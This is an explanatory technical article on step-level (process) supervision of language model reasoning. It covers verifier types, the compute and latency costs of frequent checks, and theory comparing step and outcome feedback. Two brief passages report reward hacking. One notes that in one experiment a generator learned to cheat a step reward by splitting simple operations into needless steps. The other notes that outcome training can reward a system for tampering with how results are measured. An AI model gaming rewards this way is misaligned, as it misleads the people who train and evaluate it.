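# The cost of step-by-step supervision of AI reasoning, and hierarchical and selective feedback as remedies

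## What step-level supervision is and where its costs arise

Step-level supervision, also called process supervision, is a way of training and checking language models that write out their reasoning. A person or another model judges each step separately, whereas the simpler method, outcome supervision, judges only the final answer. Step-level supervision took hold in mathematics, where a long solution can go wrong at any line, and has since spread to programming and to agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. Its drawback is that each judgement takes a person's or a computer's time, and a ten-step solution needs up to ten judgements.

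### One wrong line

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, printed a solution that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote to an easy question. In a class of 30, 20 students scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. What was the mean? The answer is 84, and the model got 83.33. Shortened, its solution and the two kinds of feedback look like this:

| What the model wrote | Outcome feedback | Step feedback |
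|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores and divide by 30 | | right |
| The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 | | right |
| That equals 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100 | | wrong |
| The total is 1,680 + 720 + 100 = 2,500 | | (labelling has stopped) |
| 2,500 ÷ 30 = 83.33 | wrong | |

The third row, line 7 of the full solution, replaces one of the two scores of 100 with an 80, so the total is 20 points too low. Everything after it is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Outcome feedback gives the whole solution a single label, which doesn't identify the line that contains the error.

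A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model works out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model reaches the correct answer, 12, but writes in one step that there are "2 days in a day". Outcome feedback rewards the solution in full, while step feedback marks that step as wrong.

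### Steps and verifiers

A step is usually a line or paragraph of reasoning, or one action of an agent. The boundaries between steps are largely a convention. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, while Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, split the text at blank lines. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, point out that the convention works badly for code. A single line of a program often makes little sense without the lines around it, so checking every line adds noise, while checking whole functions loses most of the detail. The choice of step size also affects cost, because many of the costs described below are multiplied by the number of steps.

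The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the difference between the two kinds of feedback in symbols. For a question $x$, reasoning steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and a final answer $y$, the outcome reward is a single number, 1 if a checker accepts $y$ and 0 otherwise. The process reward is a sum over the steps:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

Each term $r_t$ depends on everything written up to step $t$, so a human or automated judge must evaluate $T$ partial solutions instead of one answer. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate option, k-step supervision, in which labels are given only every k steps. At k = 1 this is nearly full process supervision, and once k reaches the length of the solution, no step labels remain.

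The model that writes the reasoning is the generator, and the model that checks it is the verifier. A verifier that scores complete solutions is called an outcome reward model (ORM), and one that scores each step is called a process reward model (PRM). The PRM of Lightman and colleagues reads a finished solution once, estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product made little difference.

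Verifiers also differ in how they reach a score. A scoring verifier outputs the number directly, while a generative verifier first writes out its own reasoning about the solution and then gives a verdict. Its score can be the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct, as in *Generative Verifiers* (2024). Both kinds can accept wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues show their PRM accepting a solution to a probability problem that counted five favourable outcomes instead of ten. The share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts is its blind-spot rate.

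### How step feedback enters training and use

Step labels can be computed automatically if the correct answer is known. The generator writes several continuations, called rollouts, from a partial solution, and the share that reach the correct answer is an estimate of whether the partial solution is sound. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes labels of this kind, in which a partial solution gets 0.6 if six rollouts in ten succeed. In the class-average problem, most rollouts from line 6 would reach 84, but most from line 7 would not.

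The simplest way to use a trained verifier is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search uses the verifier earlier, checking partial solutions and continuing only the best few after each check. This avoids generating the rest of hopeless attempts, but the generator has to wait for the verifier. Earlier checking does not always help. When Uesato and colleagues picked the best candidate after every step, final-answer errors were one to two percentage points higher than when they picked among whole solutions.

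Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself by having it attempt many problems and making the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Step rewards give the generator more to learn from per attempt, but they come from a learned model that makes errors. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that an answer checker gives sparse rewards but is hard to cheat if it is reliable. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), where 40% of the reward depended on the correctness of the steps, the generator learned to cheat by splitting simple operations into unnecessary steps.

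### Why researchers wanted it, and the first comparisons

Step feedback locates errors. Lightman and colleagues argue that this matters most on hard problems, because nearly every attempt contains a mistake somewhere and the label "wrong" carries little information. Step feedback also rewards sound reasoning over lucky answers. Uesato and colleagues argue that it has a safety benefit as well, because training on eventual results can reward a system for tampering with how people measure those results, while feedback on each action's own merits gives no credit for such later effects.

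"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" (2022) was the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task. It tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step. The outcome-trained model learned only from whether its answers were right, while the process-trained model imitated full solutions written by people.

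| Training | Verifier picks the answer? | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | no (majority vote) | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | no (majority vote) | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | yes (ORM) | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | yes (ORM) | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | yes (PRM) | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The answers were about equally good, but the outcome method needed one to four tokens of human-written text per question (a token is a word or part of one), while the process method needed hundreds. The reasoning was clearly better with process supervision. In the last two rows, though, the ORM did almost as well as the PRM, well within the noise of the human ratings, even though it was trained without step labels. Its scores agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). The likely reason is that checking the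 steps is easier for a model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 on MATH, a much harder set of problems, with a stronger model and far more labels. Paid labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The team kept the generator fixed and compared only how well each verifier chose among its solutions, up to 1,860 per problem. The PRM chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, more often than the ORM or majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 newer science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

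That comparison was not quite fair, because the two verifiers had trained on different solutions. The ORM had about ten times as many, while the PRM had solutions the team picked for being convincing but wrong. The team estimates that this selection method makes labels 2.6 times as efficient. So they ran a smaller experiment in which both verifiers trained on the same solutions, with the large PRM replacing human labellers. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. They attribute the near-tie of 2022 to scale, since a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and its advantage appears as the number of step labels grows.

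The result is less certain outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues trained scoring and generative versions of both verifiers under the same conditions. In mathematics, the scoring PRM again beat the scoring ORM. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the two performed about equally well, and the generative ORM did best overall. They attribute this partly to step labels that were noisy because another language model had produced them, and partly to PRMs' tendency to reject long solutions that recover from an early mistake. These findings limit the case for paying for step feedback at all.

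### Three separate costs

The first cost is producing labels. Lightman and colleagues' dataset averages nearly 11 human labels per solution, whereas an automatic check of the answer supplied the outcome label for free. Zheng and colleagues report averages of 7.1 and 13.4 steps per solution for two standard test sets, so needing this many labels is not unusual. Some labels are also wasted. About a quarter of those that people produced for Lightman and colleagues were never used in training, and Uesato and colleagues discarded around a fifth of theirs. But the difference in cost between step and outcome labels depends on having answers that a program can check. Without them, as Lightman and colleagues point out, a person who wants to know whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labelling the steps up to that point takes little extra work. Rollouts replace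 the labeller's wages with the computation needed to generate a set of continuations for every partial solution.

Step-level supervision also requires more computation to score outputs while the generator trains. Uesato and colleagues ran two versions of reinforcement learning. With the ORM, the generator wrote 96 full solutions per problem and the verifier scored each once. With the PRM, the generator wrote 96 candidates for each of up to 15 steps and the verifier scored them all, producing as many as 1,440 scores per problem. The generator wrote roughly the same amount in both versions, so the extra computation came from the verifier. The resulting models were within half a percentage point of each other on both kinds of error.

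The third cost is checking while the model is in use, which recurs with every question. It is measured in total computation, usually counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and in latency, which is how long the user waits. The two do not always rise together. A verifier can score 16 finished solutions in parallel with little added latency, but a check in the middle of a solution delays every step after it. The checking interval, g, is the number of steps between calls to the verifier, so g = 1 means a check on every step.

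These costs arise at different times, so reducing one can leave another unchanged or increase it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback during training, which changes the model for all later tasks, from feedback during use, which changes only the current answer. A developer pays for labels once, but the total cost of checks during use grows with the number of queries.

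*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative verifier trained on about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 used for a scoring PRM built on the same model. The verifier still beat that PRM on several benchmarks, but it typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of reasoning each time it checks a solution. Lee and colleagues, who followed the same recipe, measured 0.0306 seconds per solution for a generative PRM and 0.0005 for a scoring one, about 60 times less. At those rates, choosing the best of 16 solutions for a million questions takes about 136 hours of machine time with the generative verifier and a little over two with the scoring one. Needing fewer labels clearly outweighs the extra machine time for a small project, but may not for a busy service.

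Training with a PRM can also improve a model's answers without adding computation when the model is used. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with the PRM cut the error rate of a single unchecked answer from 41.1% to 34.4%. Drawing 96 samples from the same model and weighing them with a verifier lowered the error rate further, to 12.9%.

### Hierarchical and selective feedback

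Hierarchical and selective feedback are meant to reduce the number of judgements needed. Hierarchical feedback is given at more than one level, for example on single steps and groups of steps, or on a line of code and the block around it. It saves effort when one judgement of a group can replace separate judgements of its members.

Selective feedback goes only to steps that a rule selects, such as those where the generator's or the verifier's output is uncertain. One form is the cascade, in which a check that uses few resources covers everything and one that uses more follows only where the first is inconclusive.

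## How compute and delay grow with the number of checks

Checking half as often halves the number of verifier calls, but it rarely halves total compute or delay, because the generator still has to do its own work and an error that the verifier catches late leaves more to redo. Compute and delay also change differently with the number of checks, so each needs a separate calculation.

### Counting the computation

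*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the computation in a search where a verifier checks partial solutions every g steps. The search keeps B₁ partial solutions. In each cycle, the generator extends each of them by g − 1 steps and then writes B₂ alternative versions of the next step. The verifier scores all B₁ × B₂ candidates, and the search keeps the best B₁. When g = 1, there is no extension, and the procedure is ordinary beam search.

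A full solution has L steps, so the search takes L/g cycles. In each cycle the generator writes B₁(g − 1 + B₂) steps of T tokens each. One token costs about 2P_g operations, because the model uses each of its P_g parameters (the numbers it learned in training) in one multiplication and one addition. The verifier, with P_v parameters, makes B₁B₂ calls per cycle. Each call costs 2αP_v, where α is in effect the number of tokens the verifier processes per call. The total is:

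$$C = 2 B_1 \frac{L}{g}\left[\,T\,(g-1+B_2)\,P_g + \alpha\, B_2\, P_v\right]$$

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter generator with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, generated four alternatives per branch and ran 12 cycles at g = 1. Suppose the search also keeps 16 solutions and each step has 100 tokens. At g = 1, the generator then writes 768 steps, or 76,800 tokens, which takes about 1.08 × 10¹⁵ operations. At g = 3, the search runs four cycles instead of 12 and the generator writes 384 steps, so generation takes half as many operations.

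This saving comes from writing alternatives less often. For each step of progress, the generator writes 1 + (B₂ − 1)/g steps per kept solution, which is 4 at g = 1, 2 at g = 3 and 1.25 at g = 12. Longer intervals therefore bring diminishing gains, and the figure cannot fall below 1.

The saving also depends on how the cycle is designed. If all 64 candidates continued for g steps before the next check, the generator would write 768 steps whatever the value of g. Best-of-N works like this, since it finishes every candidate before scoring any. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, beam search with 64 candidates uses 12,010 relative units of compute. Best-of-64 uses 11,952, only half a percent less, although it makes a twelfth as many verifier calls.

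### The price of one check

The difference is so small partly because Chen and colleagues set α to 1 for scoring verifiers, reasoning that such a verifier outputs a single score. But the verifier has to read the text to score it, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. Setting α to 1 therefore counts the compute for each check as if the verifier read only one token.

The table shows the effect on the worked example, in trillions of operations. The last column assumes that the verifier rereads each candidate from its first step at every check. All figures exclude the question.

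| Checking interval g | Generation | Verifier, α = 1 | Verifier reads each new token once | Verifier rereads everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,075 | 2.3 | 230 | 1,498 |
| 2 | 672 | 1.2 | 144 | 806 |
| 3 | 538 | 0.8 | 115 | 576 |
| 4 | 470 | 0.6 | 101 | 461 |
| 12 | 336 | 0.2 | 72 | 230 |

With α = 1, checking every step adds 0.2% to the compute used for generation. If the verifier reads each new token once, it adds P_v/P_g, or about 21%, whatever the interval between checks. If it rereads the candidates at each check, verification takes more compute than generation at g = 1, because the candidates keep getting longer. For a solution of fixed length, the compute for rereading rises linearly with the number of checks. If the verifier checks every step, this compute rises roughly with the square of the solution's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

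The low value of α hardly changes the comparison between intervals. Moving from g = 1 to g = 3 halves total compute whether α is 1 or the verifier reads each token once, and saves slightly more than half if the verifier rereads everything. The value of α matters more when comparing verifiers. Chen and colleagues report that, at high budgets, a 7-billion-parameter verifier used every two steps beat the 1.5-billion one used at every step. At α = 1, the large verifier at g = 2 appears to use 37% less compute than the small one at g = 1, but if each reads every new token once, it uses 3% more. Part of the large verifier's apparent advantage at a given budget may therefore come from the low α.

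### Waiting for the verifier

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, separate computation from waiting time with two standard measures, work and depth. Work is the total number of operations. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence, which sets a lower limit on the running time. A blocking check, for which the generator stops and waits, adds to both.

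If a step takes t_s seconds to write and a check takes t_c seconds, the wait with blocking checks is:

$$\text{latency} = L\,t_s + \frac{L}{g}\,t_c$$

Delay grows linearly with the number of checks, and each check adds t_c. If a solution has 40 steps and each step takes two seconds to write, the writing alone takes 80 seconds. With one second per check, the total is 120 seconds when every step is checked, 88 when every fifth step is checked, 84 when every tenth is checked, and 81 with a single check at the end. Checking every five steps (g = 5) therefore achieves most of the possible saving.

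By this formula, fewer checks are always better, because it leaves out errors. Suppose instead that each step fails with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier is perfect, and when it finds an error the generator redoes everything since the last check. A segment of g steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)^g, so it takes 1/(1 − p)^g attempts on average. The expected time is then:

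$$\text{expected time} = \frac{L}{g}\cdot\frac{g\,t_s + t_c}{(1-p)^g}$$

For the same 40-step solution, this gives the following times in seconds:

| Checking interval g | No errors | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 122 | 133 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 123 |
| 5 | 88 | 97 | 149 |
| 10 | 84 | 103 | 241 |
| 20 | 82 | 123 | 674 |
| 40 | 81 | 182 | 5,480 |

With a 2% error rate the best interval is 5, and with a 10% rate it is 2. Each increase in the interval saves less checking time than the last, while rework grows exponentially. When errors are rare, the best interval is roughly the square root of t_c/(p·t_s). It therefore doubles if a check takes four times as long or if the generator makes a quarter as many errors.

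When the error rate is unknown and checks are quick, it is safer to check too often than too seldom. At p = 0.02, every interval from 3 to 8 steps comes within 3% of the best time. At p = 0.1, checking every step takes 8% longer than the best interval, while checking every ten steps takes almost twice as long as the best.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the exponential growth with a monkey typing at random until it reproduces a given text. With 26 letters to choose from, the monkey needs an average of 26 attempts per letter if every letter is checked, but nearly 12 million attempts per group of five letters if the check comes only after each group. The same formula gives both numbers when the failure rate per letter is 25 in 26.

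Real searches depart from these assumptions. If the verifier misses errors, the search finishes sooner but returns more wrong answers, so the formula no longer measures the time to a correct solution. If the generator fails at a hard step, it may fail the same way on the next attempt, which makes the actual wait longer than the estimate.

Parallel attempts can shorten the delay. If each step has a 2% chance of error (p = 0.02) and the generator writes four versions of every ten-step segment at once, all four fail only about 0.1% of the time. The expected time drops from 103 seconds to 84, provided that four versions take no longer to write and check than one. However, the generator writes more than three times as much text.

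### Caching, batching and overlap

Caching can reduce the computation needed for each extra check. A language model can store its intermediate results for each token as it reads, so on the next pass it needs to process only the new tokens. In the worked example, caching cuts the verifier's computation at g = 1 by a factor of 6.5, from the value in the last column of the computation table to the value in the column before it. The saved results take up memory for every candidate still in the search.

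Batching, or scoring many candidates in one pass, shortens the wait when the hardware has spare capacity, but the amount of arithmetic stays almost the same. Once the hardware is fully used, doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the time.

The generator can also keep writing while the verifier checks the previous segment. In the 40-step example without errors, a one-second check every five steps would finish well before the generator wrote the next five steps, which take ten seconds. Only the last check would add to the wait, for a total of 81 seconds instead of 88. But when a check finds an error, whatever the generator wrote in the meantime is wasted. The two models also need enough hardware to run at once without slowing each other down.

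Besta and colleagues describe this kind of overlap for training, where reward models can score finished solutions while the generator completes longer ones. Overlap is easier in training because the generator can write its next step without a score. A search that chooses between candidates must either wait for their scores or predict which candidate will win.

### Verifiers that write

A generative verifier uses far more compute per check. If it writes 1,000 tokens per check, α is at least 1,000, and verification in the worked example at g = 1 takes about 2.1 times as much compute as generation. 1,000 tokens is the low end of what Khalifa and colleagues observed for their verifier, ThinkPRM.

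The effect on waiting time is just as large. If a 100-token step takes two seconds, a 1,000-token check at the same speed takes 20 seconds. With a 2% error rate, checking every step of the 40-step solution would take 898 seconds. Checking about every 20 steps would be fastest, at 180 seconds, which is still almost twice the best time with a one-second check.

ThinkPRM repeats some of its checking because it judges all the steps so far each time it receives a partial solution. Its training examples average 1,037 tokens of checking for 9.5 steps, or about 109 per step. If the length scales with the number of steps, checking a 12-step solution after every step takes about 8,500 tokens, compared with about 1,300 for a single check at the end.

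The verifier in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping its earlier analyses and writing only about the new step, so the total amount of text it writes grows in proportion to the number of steps. For each step, it writes an analysis and then a short Python program to test the step, runs the program, and gives a verdict. Running the program adds a delay to each check.

That pause adds little accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested the verifier on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution. With eight samples per judgement, it scored 80.5 out of 100 with the full procedure and 79.3 with the written analysis alone. A version trained to answer without any reasoning scored 60.0, so the analysis adds much more accuracy than the pause.

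Long checks also vary in length, which makes the wait unpredictable. Khalifa and colleagues found that when they used a reasoning model as a verifier without special training, its accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens. Many of the inaccurate ones took 7,000 or 8,000, often because the model got stuck in a loop. Training on 1,000 well-formed examples removed most of this behaviour. The researchers think the gain in accuracy justifies the remaining overhead. They give no timings for the verifier, but they used a smaller generator for beam search than for best-of-N because the search was slow.

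Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report timings for two verifiers in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. A generative verifier that compares 16 finished solutions and picks the best took about 130 seconds per group, while their own small scoring verifier took 0.006 seconds. Writing the 16 solutions had taken about a minute, or about half as long as the generative check.

Whether to use computation for checking solutions or for generating more of them depends on the budget. Zhao and colleagues compared the two by the number of tokens used on a set of competition problems. Sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote gave better results with small budgets, while the generative verifier did better with large ones.

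### Feedback on every token

Reward-guided text generation checks every token, which is the most frequent checking possible. It leaves the generator unchanged. For each candidate token, it adds a multiple of a reward model's score to the generator's own score, then picks the next token using the adjusted scores. The method is mostly used to make answers more helpful or harmless, but it has the same problem with compute and delay as checking reasoning.

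In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the time and reward-model calls needed to summarize online posts, using a generator and a reward model of about one billion parameters each. ARGS, a conventional method, calls the reward model for each of ten candidate tokens at every position. FaRMA, the paper's own method, uses a reward model that scores every possible next token in one call. CARDS scores the text less often and regenerates text when the score is too low. The last column shows the total time divided by the number of calls.

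| Method | Generator calls per summary | Reward model calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Milliseconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | not given | 0 | 2 | |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 29 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 28 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 30 |

The time per call was almost constant in this experiment, so delay grew linearly with the number of calls. CARDS makes about a twentieth as many reward model calls as ARGS, but because it redoes work, it makes five times as many generator calls and saves only half the time.

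FaRMA uses less compute than ARGS without checking less often, and its summaries received higher average rewards (2.05 against 1.46). Training the generator itself by reinforcement learning also gave an average reward of 2.05, and the trained model needed only the original two minutes. The training took 106 minutes on one large graphics processor.

Counting calls works here because the two models are the same size. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar count for image generation, where each generated token and each verification counts as one evaluation. But its main generator has 3.4 billion parameters, while each check turns the unfinished sequence into an image and scores it with a separate model. Two evaluations can therefore take very different amounts of time, so the count alone does not show how long the checks delay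 the image.

Their study also shows why some checks take more computation than running the verifier alone. Many image generators fill in a picture from the top left corner, and a verifier can tell little from a corner. Provisionally finishing the image before scoring it solves this problem but adds a lot of generation to every check. Gao and colleagues prefer to use generators whose first tokens roughly describe the whole image, so that the verifier can judge an early version directly.

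### Measured times

Chen and colleagues describe their formula as a reliable proxy for measured latency. Their timing test paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter verifier, and both models took less time as the interval grew. However, with α = 1 and 100-token steps, the formula puts verification at about 5% of generation for this pair, which is hard to reconcile with their observation that verification makes up a growing share of the wait. The measurements support the trend the formula predicts more than they support its split between generation and verification.

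Kim and colleagues give a fuller breakdown. Their 1.5-billion-parameter generator ran on a single graphics processor and wrote several solutions in parallel to problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Whenever it wrote "Wait", about every 200 tokens, the system prompted it for an intermediate answer, which a verifier scored. A high enough score normally ends the search early, but for these timings Kim and colleagues let every solution run to the end.

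They compared three verifiers. The probe is a very small network that reads the generator's internal state. The multi-sequence verifier is a single network layer that reads the internal states behind all the answers so far and compares them. The third is a PRM with 7 billion parameters, which makes a full pass for each intermediate answer. Times are in seconds:

| Parallel solutions | Writing the reasoning | Writing intermediate answers | Probe | Multi-sequence verifier | 7B PRM | Total with the PRM |
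|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.8 | 1.5 | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 62.0 |
| 16 | 62.4 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 2.3 | 29.6 | 94.1 |
| 64 | 131.6 | 3.8 | 0.01 | 23.2 | 118.5 | 254.2 |

Increasing the number of solutions from 4 to 64 made the PRM's work take 16 times as long, while the time for writing the reasoning rose only 2.5 times, so the PRM's share of the total time grew from 12% to 47%. This is probably because writing one token at a time leaves much of the processor idle, so it can handle extra solutions with little added time. Reading long texts already keeps the processor busy, so batching them saves no time.

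Operation counts overstate the delay from a scoring verifier, because the verifier can read many tokens at once, whereas the generator has to write them in order. Judging by its size, the PRM would have needed 4.7 times as many operations as generation even if it had read each token only once, but it took slightly less time.

The probe and the multi-sequence verifier are fast because they reuse internal states that the generator has already computed. Users of a commercial model usually lack access to these states. The multi-sequence verifier's running time also grows faster than the number of solutions, because it compares them with one another. Kim and colleagues limit this growth by splitting large sets of solutions into groups of 64.

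The choice of measure can change which verifier looks better. With early stopping, the PRM gave higher accuracy than the probe for the same number of generated tokens, but much lower accuracy for the same number of seconds.

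## What theory says about how many steps need feedback

The formulas in the previous section give the cost of checks, assuming the checks are worth having. Theorists have asked how much more a learner gains from feedback on steps than from feedback on the result. Some of their theorems show almost no gain and others an exponential one, mostly because they make different assumptions about the outcome and the data.

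A learner watches random guesses at the combination of a lock with 20 dials, each with two positions. If each dial clicks when it is in the right position, one guess reveals the combination. If the lock displays only the number of right dials, about 20 guesses are enough, because each gives one equation in 20 unknowns. If the lock only opens or stays shut, opening it takes about a million guesses (2²⁰) on average.

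The clicks are step feedback, and the total and the open-or-shut signal are both outcome feedback. Replacing the clicks with the total multiplies the number of guesses needed by 20, the number of dials. Replacing the total with the open-or-shut signal multiplies it by another 50,000, and this second factor almost doubles with each extra dial.

### When the outcome is a sum

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives the best-known positive result for outcome feedback. It considers solutions of H steps in which each step earns a hidden reward and the learner sees only the sum. The learner must use a fixed collection of solutions written by another model to find a policy (a rule for choosing the next step) whose expected total reward is close to the best possible.

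Their method is simple. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible, using least squares. It fills in the missing step rewards with these estimates and passes the data to any algorithm that expects step feedback. With |D| solutions and a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, the error in the estimated value of a policy π is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

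$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

C_sa measures coverage, or how well the data include the situations π reaches. It is the largest factor by which π is more likely than the data-collecting model, π_off, to be in a given state and take a given action. Suppose the state in the lock example is just which dial is being set. The right policy sets each dial correctly with probability 1 and the random guesser does so with probability ½, so C_sa is 2.

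A stricter measure, trajectory coverage, compares the probabilities of whole solutions. For the lock it is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller number is enough for both step feedback and outcome feedback, up to a power of H. Researchers had usually assumed that outcome feedback depends on trajectory coverage.

That power can still be large. When the bound is rearranged, the number of solutions needed grows with H³, so solutions ten times as long could require a thousand times as much data. This is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether it can be lowered.

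The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The estimated reward might be half a point too high at one step and half a point too low at another, so the totals match even though both estimates are wrong. The estimated value of a new policy that takes only one of those steps would then be wrong.

Cancellation can't hide an error at a state that many solutions pass through. Suppose two openings lead to the same state and two endings lead on from it. If the data contain all four combinations and the total error is near zero in each, both openings must have nearly the same error, and both endings must have nearly the opposite one. Any mix of these openings and endings then has a total error near zero. Jia and colleagues apply this argument at every step. The argument fails at states that are rare in the data, but π visits those states at most C_sa times as often as they appear in the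 data.

The argument applies only when different solutions can reach the same state. When a language model writes token by token, the state is all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states then essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. In the lock example, if the state recorded every earlier dial, C_sa would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem would still hold, but its guarantee would be very weak. The guarantee is more useful if the reward function treats texts with the same content as one state.

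### Step rewards computed from outcomes

Jia and colleagues also prove that using the success rate of rollouts as a step reward can favour the wrong policy.

Suppose half of all rollouts from a question succeed. In solution A, the success rate is 90% after each of the first two steps, but the last step makes the answer wrong, which brings the rate to 0%. In solution B, the rate is 30% after each of the first two steps, and the last step gets the answer right, which brings it to 100%. Adding up the success rates gives A 1.8 points and B 1.6, so the failed solution earns more.

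The remedy is to reward each step by how much it changes the success rate, called the advantage. The changes in A are +0.4, 0 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5, and those in B add up to +0.5. The intermediate success rates cancel, so each total equals the final result minus the starting success rate. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best.

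### When one mistake ruins the result

A single wrong step can make the result of a proof or calculation worthless, so a sum over steps describes it poorly. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) covers outcomes that count as successes only if every step succeeds. The number of solutions a learner needs in these cases can grow as 2^H, even when state-action coverage stays constant. The paper puts reward modelling for mathematics in this category because mathematical verifiers usually accept a solution only if every step is valid.

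That result applies to fixed data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that collects its own data as it improves. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under a related coverage condition, but it also constructs problems where outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback.

These are worst cases, and how close a real model comes to them depends on how often it succeeds. A generator that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 36% of attempts, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. At 50% per step, it completes all 20 about once in a million attempts. Lightman and colleagues likewise argue that step feedback matters most on hard problems.

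### The critical horizon

*The Critical Horizon*, by the operations researcher Seyed Emadi, treats reasoning like a production line where final inspection reveals a defect but not the stage that caused it. Emadi asks how far back from the outcome a learner can still judge a step.

The model sorts partial solutions into a few states, such as "on track", "minor error" and "fatal error", regardless of wording. Later steps can repair an error or introduce a new one, so solutions that differ at step t become more alike over time. The coefficient η is the largest share of that difference that can survive one step, ranging from 0, where a single step erases the difference, to 1, where all of it can survive. Emadi measures the difference with the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from samples.

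If a good and a bad version of step t differ by Δ² at first, the difference visible in the outcome is at most η^(H−t)Δ². Telling them apart takes roughly the inverse of this number of outcomes. With n outcomes, the learner can therefore judge steps at most this far from the end:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

A check partway through works like an extra outcome, so a step's signal only has to remain detectable until the next check. Each stretch between checks can be no longer than the critical horizon, which requires at least ⌈H/H_crit⌉ − 1 checks. The table applies the formulas to a 300-step solution with a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1. The last two columns give the approximate minimum number of outcomes needed to judge the hardest step, omitting a small correction for the error rate.

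| η | Critical horizon in steps | Minimum number of checks | Outcomes without checks | Outcomes with that many checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,146 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 224 | 1 | 48 million | 22,000 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 380,000 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 9 | 3 × 10⁴⁷ | 440,000 |

More data help very little. At η = 0.9, doubling the number of outcomes extends the horizon by 6.6 steps. The value of η matters far more, but Emadi leaves estimating it from data to future work. The value 0.7 comes from a made-up three-state example. If instead each step had a 1% chance of a fatal error and nothing repaired one, η would be 0.99, and a 300-step solution would need no checks. Developers therefore can't yet use the formula to work out how many checks a given model needs.

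Steps beyond the horizon also have little effect on the result, at least at the generator's current ability. With a million outcomes, a step at the horizon changes the probability of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Misjudging one such step matters little to a developer who only wants right answers, although many small effects can add up, and they can grow as the generator improves. The horizon is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants every step to be sound.

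### Why more rollouts help little

Another way to get more signal is to sample many rollouts from the same starting point. If the results of any two have correlation ρ, then W rollouts are worth only this many independent ones:

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

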